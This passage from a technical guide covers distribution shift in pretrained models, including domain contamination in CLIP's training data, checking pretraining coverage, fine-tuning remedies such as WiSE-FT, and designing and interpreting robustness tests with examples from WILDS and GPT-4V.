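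The team then removed 8.3 million of about 201 million web images, taking out every one that was more similar to a test sketch than any ImageNet training image was. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.78% on ImageNet Sketch, down from 50.21%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same ordinary accuracy, would be expected to score about 14%. Near-duplicates therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

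Removing close matches to the test sketches still leaves many other sketches in the pretraining data. If the test contains a sketch of a particular dog, for example, a sketch of a cat may remain. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this and did not claim to have measured performance on an unseen style.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes copies of test images from domain contamination. Domain contamination means that the training data contains the kind of input that a test treats as new. The researchers sorted images into natural images, which keep fine texture; renditions such as sketches, paintings and clip art, which simplify it; and ambiguous images.

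People labelled 19,000 random images from a deduplicated version of LAION-400M, which has about 200 million images. Researchers trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and used the rest for validation and testing. They set the thresholds so that 98% of the validation images assigned to a class belonged there. This meant discarding many usable images, and the natural-image classifier found only 41% of the natural images in the validation set. The process produced one set of 57 million natural images and another of 16 million renditions.

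At these strict thresholds, at least 7.90% of the web images were renditions, against 0.40% of ImageNet's training images. The set from the 2023 pruning experiment, after the removal of close matches to six tests, still contained at least 6.40%. The team also removed misplaced images from the tests, since some supposed rendition tests contained ordinary photographs. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of equal size:

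| 57 million training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| Random web images | 36.99% | 39.58% |
| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images rose slightly. The many ambiguous images among the random web images are unlikely to explain the gap between the first two rows, because adding only clear renditions restored the accuracy (third row). The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so there is no sign that more natural images alone would close the gap.

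### Recombining familiar objects and styles

The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible if CLIP can combine a style and an object that it has seen separately, but struggles when the style is missing from its training data. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* with smaller CLIP models. They trained the models mostly on photographs, varied which other styles they added, and tested them on sketches of selected objects.

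| Images added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles, plus sketches of objects that were wrong answers in the test | 28.1% |
| Other styles, plus sketches of objects that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
| Other styles, plus sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

The second row supports the view that features carry over, since paintings and clip art helped with sketches the model had never seen. The last row shows how much more the model gains from seeing sketches in training. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the 2023 models did well after pruning because they recombined objects with the sketches that remained, though they say other factors could have contributed.

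The third row shows a risk of partial coverage. A model that has seen sketches of only some objects may learn that every sketch shows one of those objects. A medical model could similarly associate a new scanner with the few diagnoses it has seen in that scanner's images. Recombination can also fail almost completely. On quickdraw images, which are very crude doodles, one model scored 50.7% on objects it had seen drawn that way and 1.7% on the others.

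*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) reports that CLIP handles new combinations of objects better the more often each object appeared in pretraining.

### What coverage is worth

Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded in 2024 that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalization to new domains. As a claim about what the models learn, this is a little too strong, since the model trained only on natural images still did far better than chance on renditions. Coverage is also exactly what some users want. If a hospital's scanners were well represented in pretraining, its doctors benefit from the resulting accuracy whether or not it counts as generalization. Where coverage has a gap, a modest amount of new data may fill it, since models in the same study that started with more natural images needed fewer added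 renditions to reach a given accuracy.

If a model scores well because its pretraining data covered the test conditions, the score is weak evidence of how it will perform in conditions nobody has recorded. A driving company can collect data in snow before it opens a service in a snowy region, but no one can collect observations of a summer hotter than any so far. The closest substitute is simulated data, which some climate emulators are trained on. A test on recorded conditions, however varied, may therefore greatly overstate how well a model will perform in unrecorded ones.

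It is uncertain how closely these numbers apply to climate, medicine and driving. A change from photographs to sketches is large and easy to see, while images from two scanners may differ in ways people can't see. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expected domain contamination to matter in other domains but did not test any.

### Checking coverage when the data are open

The following procedure combines the methods above:

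1. List combinations of conditions and answers, such as pneumonia on images from a particular scanner, or cyclists in snow at night. Finding the scanner or the snow alone is not enough.
2. Search the metadata for dates, places and devices. For numerical data such as temperatures, compare the expected values with the recorded range for the same place and season.
3. Collect examples from the deployment setting and find the nearest neighbour of each in the pretraining data. Set the threshold for a match from distances within the pretraining data, and check it on inputs that should not match.
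4. Look at the matched pairs to see what they have in common.
5. To estimate how common a condition is, label a random sample of the pretraining data, train a classifier on it, and run the classifier over the rest.
6. Compare the model's accuracy on covered and uncovered examples. If the budget allows, train a version without the condition.

Step 5 is harder than it looks when the condition is rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a million driving clips show snow, and that a classifier flags 90% of these and 1% of the rest. It would flag 900 clips with snow and 9,990 without, so only about 8% of the flagged clips would show snow. On a test set with equal numbers of each, that figure would be about 99%. Someone therefore has to check a sample of the clips flagged in the real data.

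*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) shows how steps 3, 4 and 6 work in medicine. The researchers compared images from three medical question-answering tests with 1.85 million figures from articles in PubMed Central, a common source of pretraining data for open medical models. They set the similarity threshold for a match so that only 1% of a sample of the figures matched any of the remaining figures. As a check, they ran 2,000 paintings and 2,000 everyday photographs through the same process, and none matched.

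With one embedding model, 19.8% of the images in the SLAKE test had a match, compared with 4.2% with a stricter model. For VQA-RAD, the test with the least sign of contamination overall, the figures were 4.9% and 0.9%. SLAKE had the higher rate with both models, but the choice of model changed the estimate for each test more than fourfold.

Xu and colleagues found at most one exact duplicate among the 20 SLAKE images flagged by either model. The others showed the same type of scan from the same angle but of different patients. The models they tested were not consistently more likely to produce the correct answers for flagged images, and the differences were about as small for BLIP-2, a general model with no documented training on medical questions. So an embedding match may show only that the pretraining data included that kind of view, which does not mean that the data covered the disease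 or that the model learned to recognize it.

### What can be inferred when the data are undisclosed

Documentation can settle some cases without access to the data. If pretraining ended before a scanner went on sale, the data cannot include its images, though they may include images from similar machines. If the documentation is not enough, a public dataset can be searched in place of the undisclosed pretraining data. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) searched YFCC100M, a Flickr collection that overlaps with the training data of OpenAI's CLIP, for close matches to test images. Removing the matched test images lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-V2, which suggests that some of its robustness came from overlap. This evidence is limited, because the removed images may have been easier. A public dataset is also better for showing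 coverage than for ruling it out, because a condition missing from it could still be in the undisclosed data.

Other methods look for signs that a model has trained on a particular test. One compares the probability the model assigns to the test in its published order with the probability it assigns to shuffled versions. A model that trained on the published file may assign a higher probability to the published order. Xu and colleagues found this pattern in all five medical and general models they checked on a public copy of the OmniMedVQA test, but not in BLIP-2, their control. On another test, BLIP-2 showed the pattern too, probably because the file groups questions by source image. Two other detectors flagged BLIP-2 about as strongly as the suspected models, so a result without such a control is hard to trust. Even a reliable detector can show only that the test leaked into the training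 data, not which wider conditions the data covered.

If the model's weights are available, researchers can try to make the model forget a condition. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP not to distinguish DomainNet images from random noise, while continuing to train it on ordinary captioned images. DomainNet contains photographs, sketches and images in other styles. Accuracy on its sketches fell to 45.5%, from 57.2% for a model that received only the ordinary training. But accuracy on ImageNet also fell, from 52.0% to 48.8%, so the method is only a rough substitute for training a model without DomainNet images.

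A user with labelled examples from the deployment setting may find it most practical to measure how well the model already handles them. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) calculated the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of each image and its correct label before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on other kinds of images, accuracy ranged from almost zero where this similarity was lowest to nearly perfect where it was highest. The similarity between an image and its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M was a much weaker predictor of accuracy.

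A low score can mean that the pretraining data lacked such images or that the model learned them badly, and both are reasons for caution. All the fine-tuning methods that Teterwak and colleagues tested did poorly on low-scoring images, and the newest did no better than a combination of older ones.

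## Choosing and fine-tuning a pretrained model

People who work with satellite images or X-rays can usually choose between models pretrained on that kind of data and models pretrained on ordinary photographs. They must then decide how much of the chosen model to retrain. Satellite imagery offers the best comparison of the two kinds of model, because researchers have released several dozen models for it. Pretraining on satellite images has mostly not given the expected advantage over pretraining on photographs, even though it should cover more of the conditions in which the model will be used.

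### Satellite pretraining against general pretraining

In *EarthShift*, Doerksen and Kerner (2026) tested eight foundation models for satellite imagery on 11 tasks. They paired each dataset with a shifted one that differed in, for example, region, period or sensor, and covered five types of shift. The satellite models did about 20% worse on the shifted data, whatever their architecture, size, pretraining or method of fine-tuning. General vision models and fully supervised models were about as robust. No satellite model was best throughout. After full fine-tuning, the top three each led on one or two types of shift.

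Two other studies had similar results. Turkoglu and Aasen (2026), in *Are Earth Observation Foundation Models Really Foundation Models?*, classified crops in regions the models had not trained on and found that pretraining gave inconsistent or marginal gains over random starting weights. *MMEarth-Bench* (2026) reports that pretraining tends to improve robustness when labels are scarce, but models still generalize poorly to new places.

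A model that loses accuracy in bad conditions is less dangerous if its stated confidence falls too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence falls with accuracy for 16 encoders, the parts of a model that turn an image into features. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven had learned from photographs, and one used random, untrained filters. The team froze each encoder, trained only a final layer, and then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five strengths.

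They measured calibration by sorting predictions into 15 bins by stated confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions n_b in each bin b out of N in total:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

A model that was 90% confident about every image but right about only half of them would have an ECE of 0.4.

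| Average over four classification datasets | Satellite pretraining | Photograph pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean images | 84.7% | 83.9% |
| ECE, clean images | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| ECE, cloud at strength 3 of 5 | 0.400 | 0.241 |
| The same, after temperature scaling | 0.403 | 0.251 |

The two groups were practically equal on clean images. Under shift, the satellite encoders were slightly less accurate on average and clearly more overconfident, with a higher ECE for all three kinds of damage at all five strengths. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a model's scores by a constant, did not help because the team fitted the constant on clean images, as a user normally would. Setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions stopped helping as the damage grew. Replacing the final layer with one based on a Gaussian process roughly halved the error under heavy cloud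 but tripled it on clean images.

Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite encoders' features change too little when cloud covers the image, so the final layer has no signal to lower its confidence. The evidence is only a correlation, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, had similarly rigid features but was the least overconfident of all. The satellite and photograph encoders also differed in architecture, size and training recipe. Pretraining on photographs often includes blurred and recoloured copies, which could explain the photograph encoders' advantage. The size of the gap may not carry over to real clouds or fine-tuned models, because the team used artificial damage and never fine-tuned the encoders.

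In these results, leaderboard rank was a poor predictor of performance under shift. The rank correlation between the encoders' scores on clean images and under strength-3 cloud was 0.39 for accuracy and 0.07 for calibration.

Results in radiology give more support to pretraining on the field's own data. *nnFoundation* (2026) pretrained models on 3D scans, fine-tuned them on one dataset and tested them on others from different sites, scanners and patients. The models clearly beat versions trained from scratch and had the best scores under shift of all the models tested. This shows that the pretraining helped, but not whether the gain came from the type of data or from the scale and training method.

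Medical pretraining does not always work either. *From Adults to Children* (2026) tested adult chest X-ray models on children's X-rays. RAD-DINO, which was pretrained on chest X-rays, kept an AUC close to 0.80 whether the researchers trained only the last layer, part of the model or all of it. BioViL-T, which was pretrained on medical images and text, was much less robust, possibly because its architecture is older.

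### Predicting robustness without shifted data

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) compared nine foundation models for data in tables. These models take labelled rows as input and predict the labels of new rows without changing their weights. The three tasks were to predict loan repayment, high lead levels in children's blood and voting. The new rows had a different mix of outcomes or came from a different income group or region.

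AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060, depending on the type of shift. Models with better ordinary scores usually did better under shift as well, but their scores did not fall by less. A user without shifted data could reasonably pick the model with the best ordinary score, provided they expect a drop. On loan repayment, though, two models with middling ordinary scores did best under shift.

Loza and colleagues also conclude that pretraining on real tables rather than synthetic ones does not improve robustness. That conclusion is less certain, because they place Google's TabFM in the real-data group but describe its training data as synthetic.

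Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, tried to predict how much accuracy a model loses under shift from its weights alone. Their statistics describe the singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in each direction. One example is the stable rank, where σ₁ is the largest singular value:

$$\text{sr}(W) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

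A matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 11/9, or about 1.2, because one direction dominates. If all three values were equal, the stable rank would be 3. The team's theory links a wider spread in a model's features to a larger loss of accuracy, but the weights reflect that spread differently in different kinds of model.

Across all 116 models, the best single statistic had an average correlation of only 0.25 with the loss of accuracy. Dividing the models into 15 groups by architecture and pretraining method, and choosing a statistic for each group, raised the average to 0.82. The chosen statistics ranked 92% of the model pairs within a group correctly.

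That figure is probably optimistic, because the team chose the statistics using the same models, and each group had only 5 to 16 models. With five models, a random ranking matches the true order or its exact reverse one time in 60, so a search through several statistics can easily find a good fit by luck. In six of the 15 groups, the number of parameters predicted robustness at least as well as the chosen statistic. More convincingly, the team recorded in advance its predictions for the direction of the relationship in new families of models for brain recordings, genomes and proteins, and was right each time. But the method cannot compare models from different groups, such as a CLIP model and an ordinary image classifier, which users often have to choose between.

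### How fine-tuning can distort pretrained features

Linear probing trains only a network's head, its last layer, and leaves the features unchanged. Full fine-tuning updates every weight and usually gives better accuracy on ordinary test data. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) showed that full fine-tuning can be less accurate than linear probing under distribution shift. Fine-tuning changes the features for inputs like those in the task data but leaves the features for other inputs largely unchanged, so a head that fits the changed features no longer fits the rest. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

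To illustrate the mechanism, suppose a river rises by 4 × rainfall + 4 × snowmelt, with all quantities measured as deviations from normal. Pretraining has found a useful feature, rainfall + snowmelt, with a weight of 1 on each. The head multiplies this feature by v, which starts at 1. All the task data come from places without snow.

Linear probing raises v to 4, which makes the model correct everywhere. Full fine-tuning changes v and the rainfall weight together. Both start at 1, and they grow at the same rate because, with squared error, the gradient of each is proportional to the other. They stop at 2, since 2 × 2 = 4 fits the task data perfectly. The snowmelt weight stays at 1 because snowmelt is zero in every example. The model then multiplies snowmelt by 2 × 1 = 2, which is half the correct value, and we can't detect this error from the task data.

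| Method | Head v | Feature weights (rainfall, snowmelt) | Resulting formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the task | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 × rainfall + 1 × snowmelt |
| Full fine-tuning | 2 | 2, 1 | 4 × rainfall + 2 × snowmelt |
| Last layer only | 4 | 1, 1 | 4 × rainfall + 4 × snowmelt |
| Last layer first, then everything | 4 | 1, 1 | 4 × rainfall + 4 × snowmelt |
| Average of the first two rows' weights | 1.5 | 1.5, 1 | 2.25 × rainfall + 1.5 × snowmelt |

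Kumar and colleagues prove a general result for two-layer linear networks. If the pretrained features are perfect and the new inputs lie partly outside the directions covered by the task data, linear probing makes no error under shift, while full fine-tuning from a random head makes some error at every point in training, so stopping early does not remove it. In their experiments, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy under shift even when the team used the shifted test data to decide when to stop, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

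### Training the last layer first

The remedy follows from the example, where the features changed only because the head started in the wrong place. It has two steps:

1. Freeze the pretrained features and train the head on the task data.
2. Keep that head, unfreeze the other layers, and fine-tune the whole model.

In the river example, the first step removes all the error, so the second changes nothing. In a real network, some error remains after the first step, so the second still changes the features, but much less than ordinary fine-tuning does. On one of the animal datasets, they moved less than a tenth as far.

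| Method | Ordinary data, average | Shifted data, average | Satellite images, North America | Satellite images, Africa and Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% | 56.5% | 32.0% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% | 49.1% | 36.6% |
| Last layer first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% | 51.8% | 36.8% |

The averages cover six ordinary test sets and ten shifted ones. For the satellite images, the models trained only on North America. Training the last layer first gained almost 5 points in Africa and Europe but lost almost 5 in North America, and it did barely better in Africa and Europe than training the last layer alone (linear probing). Kumar and colleagues suggest that the pretrained features did not suit satellite images well. Full fine-tuning also beat linear probing on two of the ten shifts, where the new images were collected to closely resemble the old ones.

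### Averaging the weights from before and after

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed a different remedy, called WiSE-FT, for models that can already do the task zero-shot:

1. Save the zero-shot model's weights, θ₀.
2. Fine-tune the model in the usual way to get new weights, θ₁.
3. Combine each pair of weights as (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, with α between 0 and 1. They recommend α = 0.5 when there is no better information.

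The averaged model is a single network that takes no more compute to run than either original. Averaging two networks trained from different random weights normally produces a useless one. Averaging works here because fine-tuning started from θ₀, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two sets of weights.

| CLIP model | ImageNet | Average over five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
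| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fully fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Averaged, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |

These results also show a limit of the head-based explanation, since a good starting head does not always protect the features. Wortsman's team began fine-tuning with CLIP's zero-shot head, which already suited the task, and the model still lost almost 5 points under shift.

Averaging also made the choice of learning rate matter much less. Without averaging, the team found that two learning rates could give ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart but differ by as much as 8 points under shift. Ordinary validation data cannot show which setting is better under shift. Users can also try several values of α without training again. On a shifted satellite test, averaging scored 3.5 points higher than fine-tuning alone, even though the zero-shot model was right less than 30% of the time.

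### How the remedies have held up

Recent work on image classification supports weight averaging. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned a large CLIP-type model on one collection of bird images and tested it on another. Averaging at α = 0.5 raised the model's score on the second collection from 71.6 to 82.3 and on the first from 91.1 to 91.5. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) presents a method that adjusts the changes made by fine-tuning according to their singular values. This method improved both ordinary and shifted accuracy, and combining it with WiSE-FT improved them further.

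*RoFt-Mol* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of fine-tuning models that predict the properties of molecules, including molecules with unfamiliar structures or sizes. WiSE-FT worked well for classification but less well for numerical predictions. A related method, L²-SP, did better on numerical predictions. It penalizes the distance from the pretrained weights during training, instead of averaging the weights afterwards.

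The river example suggests a possible reason. The averaged model predicts the size of the rise badly, even in places without snow, because averaging has shrunk both weights. If the task were only to say whether the river is above or below its normal level, only the ratio between the weights would matter. Averaging moves the ratio of the snowmelt weight to the rainfall weight from one half to two thirds, closer to the correct value of one. With L²-SP, training can still correct the scale. Most weather and climate forecasts are numbers, so WiSE-FT's success on photographs is weak evidence that it will help with these forecasts.

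In speech recognition, *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026) reports that moving a fine-tuned model's weights back toward the original steadily increased its errors on the main test. The test recordings came from sources that also supplied training data, so this mainly shows that averaging the two sets of weights can reduce accuracy under familiar conditions, not that it does so under distribution shift.

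Training the last layer first has a more mixed record. With one molecular model, Liu and colleagues found that it gave an average AUC of 0.727 on unfamiliar structures, compared with 0.738 for full fine-tuning. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) found that, in small networks, training the last layer first distorted features about as much as full fine-tuning did, though the models still generalized somewhat better. Giving the two layers very different learning rates avoided almost all the distortion.

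Full fine-tuning can also help. In medical image segmentation, where a model outlines an organ or lesion, *MedFM-Robust* (2026) found that it gave the best accuracy on clean images and competitive robustness to 19 kinds of image damage. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning improved the overall ranking of every model tested. By contrast, in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026), a method that uses frozen features beat fine-tuning of the same model on every dataset.

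Much of this disagreement makes sense if the effect of fine-tuning depends on how well the pretrained features already suit the task. Distorting the features can do damage only if they were good to begin with. The chest X-ray results fit this explanation. RAD-DINO changed little with fine-tuning. DINOv2, a general image model, had a much larger gap between adults and children when the researchers trained only its last layer, and it gained more from further training. On average, training part of the model gave most of the improvement of full fine-tuning.

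### Correcting bias with a small amount of data

None of these methods removes a bias in the task data, such as the link between cats and indoor settings. But the features often include both the animal and the background, in which case changing how the head weighs them may be enough.

Deep Feature Reweighting does this by retraining only the last layer on data with the same number of examples from each group. In the cat example, that would mean equal numbers of indoor cats, outdoor cats, indoor dogs and outdoor dogs. The background then carries no information about the animal, so using it would not improve the last layer's predictions on this data.

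Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined this reweighting method with pretraining and tested it on satellite images taken later than the training data. They scored each model by its accuracy in the region where it did worst. The combination added more effective robustness than either method alone. It also corrected most of the errors that each method had corrected separately, which suggests that pretraining helped with the later years and reweighting with the neglected regions.

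When balanced data are hard to find, it may be possible to make them. In CelebA, gender is a misleading cue for recognizing blond hair. Cohen-Wang and colleagues edited a copy of each of 32 photos to change only the hair colour. Together, the originals and copies made 64 examples in which gender, age and hairstyle no longer predicted hair colour. They used only photos of women, to test whether the data needed to be varied as well as balanced.

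| Model | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP | All of CelebA | High accuracy, very little effective robustness |
| Pretrained CLIP | 64 edited and original photos | High accuracy and high effective robustness |
| Trained from scratch | Edited and original photos | High effective robustness, much lower accuracy even with many more photos |

The pretrained model also generalized from women to men better than models trained from scratch did. Editing worked better than choosing equal numbers of photos from each group.

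Hair colour is an easy case because editing software can change it without altering anything else, and anyone can check the result. Adding pneumonia to an X-ray is harder, and the software might leave traces that become a new shortcut. Both methods also require knowing which feature is misleading. For a problem like the one in Zech's pneumonia data, it is probably safer to start by choosing real images so that the disease is equally common at each hospital.

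### The choices in order

1. Shortlist at least one model pretrained on the field's own data and one general model. If labels are plentiful, include a model trained from scratch, since the satellite results give no reason to assume that it will lose.
2. Train only the last layer of each pretrained model, and compare them on examples from the expected conditions. This is cheap, because the frozen encoder has to process each example only once. If anyone will act on the model's confidence, compare calibration too.
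3. If the best model is not accurate enough, fine-tune its other layers, starting from the trained last layer. Try updating only some of them before updating all. The last-layer-only model is worth keeping, because it may still do better under a large shift.
4. For classification with a model that works zero-shot, average the weights from before and after fine-tuning. The strongest evidence for any of these remedies supports this one, and it needs no further training. For numerical predictions, a penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights is the better first choice.
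5. If the task data contain a known bias, retrain the last layer on balanced examples at the end, because more training on the biased data could bring the bias back. A few dozen carefully balanced examples may do more good here than thousands of new ones with the same bias.

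## Designing a test and reading its score

A test for distribution shift has to hold out whole hospitals, years or cities, because a random sample of the developer's own data cannot show how well a model will perform under new conditions.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets and a good template for tests of distribution shift. Each example is labelled with its domain, such as the hospital, camera or country it came from. In one of the datasets, Camelyon17, the task is to decide whether small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals contain tumour. Networks trained on some of the hospitals correctly classified 93.2% of new patches from those hospitals, but only 70.3% of patches from a hospital they had not trained on. Splitting the patches randomly into training and test sets would have given a figure close to 93.2%.

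### What to hold out

The right split depends on what will differ in use.

| What will differ | What to hold out | What must not end up on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | All patients from several hospitals | Images of the same patient or slide |
| Year | Everything after a cut-off date | Consecutive days of the same weather |
| Region | Whole countries or large blocks | Neighbouring places |
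| Storm strength | Every storm above a threshold | Earlier hours of the same storm |
| City | All trips in several cities | Trips by visiting test cars |

The last column matters because a model can score well on near-copies of its training examples without having learned anything that carries over.

Developers need a third set of data for choosing settings, such as when to stop training. If they use the test set for this, they tune the model to conditions that are meant to be new. In their satellite dataset, Koh and colleagues train on images from before 2013, choose settings on images from 2013 to 2015, and test on images from 2016 onwards. The middle set therefore has a similar but not identical shift to the test set.

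A test on thousands of patches from one unseen hospital shows only how well a model performs at that hospital. Across repeated training runs on Camelyon17, accuracy at the unseen hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, and accuracy could differ again at a second unseen hospital. Holding out each hospital in turn and reporting all the results is safer.

WILDS can't show how often distribution shift does harm, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which standard models lost a lot of accuracy. They also examined real shifts that caused no appreciable loss, including a change of location in a task of recognizing objects from cars.

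### How much of a drop comes from the shift

A model may do worse in a new place simply because the task is harder there. Koh and colleagues give the example of counting wheat heads, which is harder where the wheat grows more densely, so even a model trained on local images would make more mistakes there.

To separate the two causes, the developer can train a second model on a mixture M of old and new data, of the same total size as the old training set. Write A(X→Y) for the accuracy of a model trained on X and tested on Y, with P for the old conditions and Q for the new ones. Then

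$$A(P \to P) - A(P \to Q) = \underbrace{A(P \to P) - A(M \to Q)}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{A(M \to Q) - A(P \to Q)}_{\text{shift}}$$

Suppose a pneumonia model correctly classifies 90% of images from the hospitals it was trained on and 78% from a new one, while a model trained partly on the new hospital's images reaches 82% there. Of the 12-point drop, 8 points come from harder cases and 4 from the shift. This split is approximate, because the second model has to fit both kinds of data and may do worse at the new hospital than a model trained only on that hospital's images.

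Koh and colleagues tested models on later satellite images. In the worst region, models trained only on earlier years were 32.3% accurate, while models that had also trained on some later images were 48.6% accurate. Both figures come from later images, so the gap cannot be explained by later images being harder. Some driving tests control for difficulty in a similar way, using paired routes that differ in one condition.

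### Worst groups, errors and drops

An average can hide a group for which the model hardly works. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group g:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{worst}} = \min_g \text{Acc}_g$$

One of the WILDS datasets tests models on detecting toxic online comments. Standard models classified 92.2% of comments correctly on average, but only 56.0% in the worst group. Each group contains comments that mention the same demographic group and have the same toxicity label. A training method that gives more weight to the worst group raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%. On the other datasets, this method and two others designed for distribution shift generally failed to beat standard training.

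Worst-group accuracy is unreliable when groups are small. If a model is truly 80% accurate in each of 20 groups, and the test has 50 examples per group, the lowest of the 20 scores will be around 69% by chance. Each group therefore needs enough examples to keep the margin of error small. For product reviews, where each reviewer is a group, Koh and colleagues use the tenth percentile of accuracy across reviewers instead of the minimum, which makes the result less sensitive to a low score that occurs by chance for one reviewer.

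The size of the drop is another common measure, but it can rank models differently from their errors under shift, as these invented figures show:

| Model | Accuracy at old hospitals | Accuracy at new hospital | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 15 | 16% |
| B | 78% | 75% | 3 | 4% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |

Accuracy under shift is the right basis for choosing a model. A makes the fewest errors at the new hospital, so patients there would be better off with it, even though its accuracy drops the most and the coin toss's drops the least. The drop shows how far to discount a score from familiar conditions, and effective robustness is the better measure of whether pretraining added anything.

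### GPT-4V on 13 datasets

The study by Han and colleagues is too old to show what current models can do, but its tables are good practice in reading scores. In late 2023, they tested CLIP, OpenAI's GPT-4V, and LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, on 13 datasets designed for distribution shift. They used each model zero-shot and gave it a list of possible answers. Seven datasets contained natural images, four contained medical images and two contained pictures of molecules. The table covers eight of the datasets, with about 1,800 random examples from each.

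| Dataset | Possible answers | Random guessing | CLIP | LLaVA | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, everyday objects | 65 | 2% | 78% | 70% | 89% |
| DomainNet, objects in several styles | 345 | under 1% | 58% | 37% | 68% |
| FMoW, land use from satellites | 62 | 2% | 16% | 15% | 24% |
| Camelyon17, tumour patches | 2 | 50% | 50% | 51% | 51% |
| HAM10000, skin diseases | 7 | 14% | 23% | 16% | 34% |
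| NIH-Chest, X-rays | 15 | 7% | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| COVID, types of pneumonia | 3 | 33% | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| DrugOOD, activity of molecules | 2 | 50% | 52% | 52% | 49% |

These percentages are hard to compare across rows, because the number of possible answers varies so much. GPT-4V's 24% on satellite images is well above guessing, while its 51% on tumour patches may be no better than a coin toss. It was right about 923 of 1,799 patches, a proportion of 0.513, and the usual 95% interval is

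$$0.513 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.513 \times 0.487}{1799}} = 0.513 \pm 0.023$$

or 49.0% to 53.6%. This includes 50%, so the result is consistent with guessing.

The formula understates the uncertainty because it treats the patches as independent. Camelyon17's patches come from only 50 slides, and a model that misreads one patch will probably misread others from the same slide. If each slide supplies m patches and results within a slide have a correlation of ρ, the interval widens by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With 36 patches per slide and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is about 2.1, and the interval runs from roughly 46% to 56%.

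The study does not show that distribution shift caused GPT-4V's failure on tumour patches, because it has no score from familiar conditions for comparison. GPT-4V may be unable to do the task even under familiar conditions, in which case the shift could not have lowered its accuracy. The good results are ambiguous too. OpenAI had not disclosed the pretraining data, so domain contamination may explain part of the 89% on Office-Home. Han and colleagues suspected that two of the other natural-image datasets had been in the pretraining data of all three models.

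Recalculating percentages from the counts can also reveal errors. For VLCS, another set of natural images, the table gives GPT-4V's accuracy as 0.888, next to a count of 1,455 correct out of 1,799, which is 0.809. CLIP's count is also 1,455, so the error may be in the count rather than the percentage. GPT-4V beat CLIP by 8 points if the percentage is right, but tied with it if the count is right.

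### A perfect score from guessing

Han and colleagues also tested the models on examples that CLIP had got wrong. On tumour patches, GPT-4V answered 157 of these and got them all right. They took results of this kind as a sign that GPT-4V stays robust where CLIP struggles, but GPT-4V did no better than chance on the tumour task overall.

The likely explanation is that each model gave nearly the same answer to every patch. If CLIP always answers "tumour", all its mistakes are on normal patches. A model that always answers "normal" will get every one of those patches right, though it is right only half the time overall. A model that nearly always answers "tumour" will get almost none of them right. LLaVA got 5 of 180 right.

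This is an inference, since the tables don't show how often each model gave each answer, but other results support it. On each of the two molecule datasets, GPT-4V was right on all 100 of CLIP's failures but scored near 50% overall. CLIP and LLaVA had almost identical totals on random molecules, with 924 and 923 correct out of 1,772 in one dataset and 858 and 859 out of 1,800 in the other.

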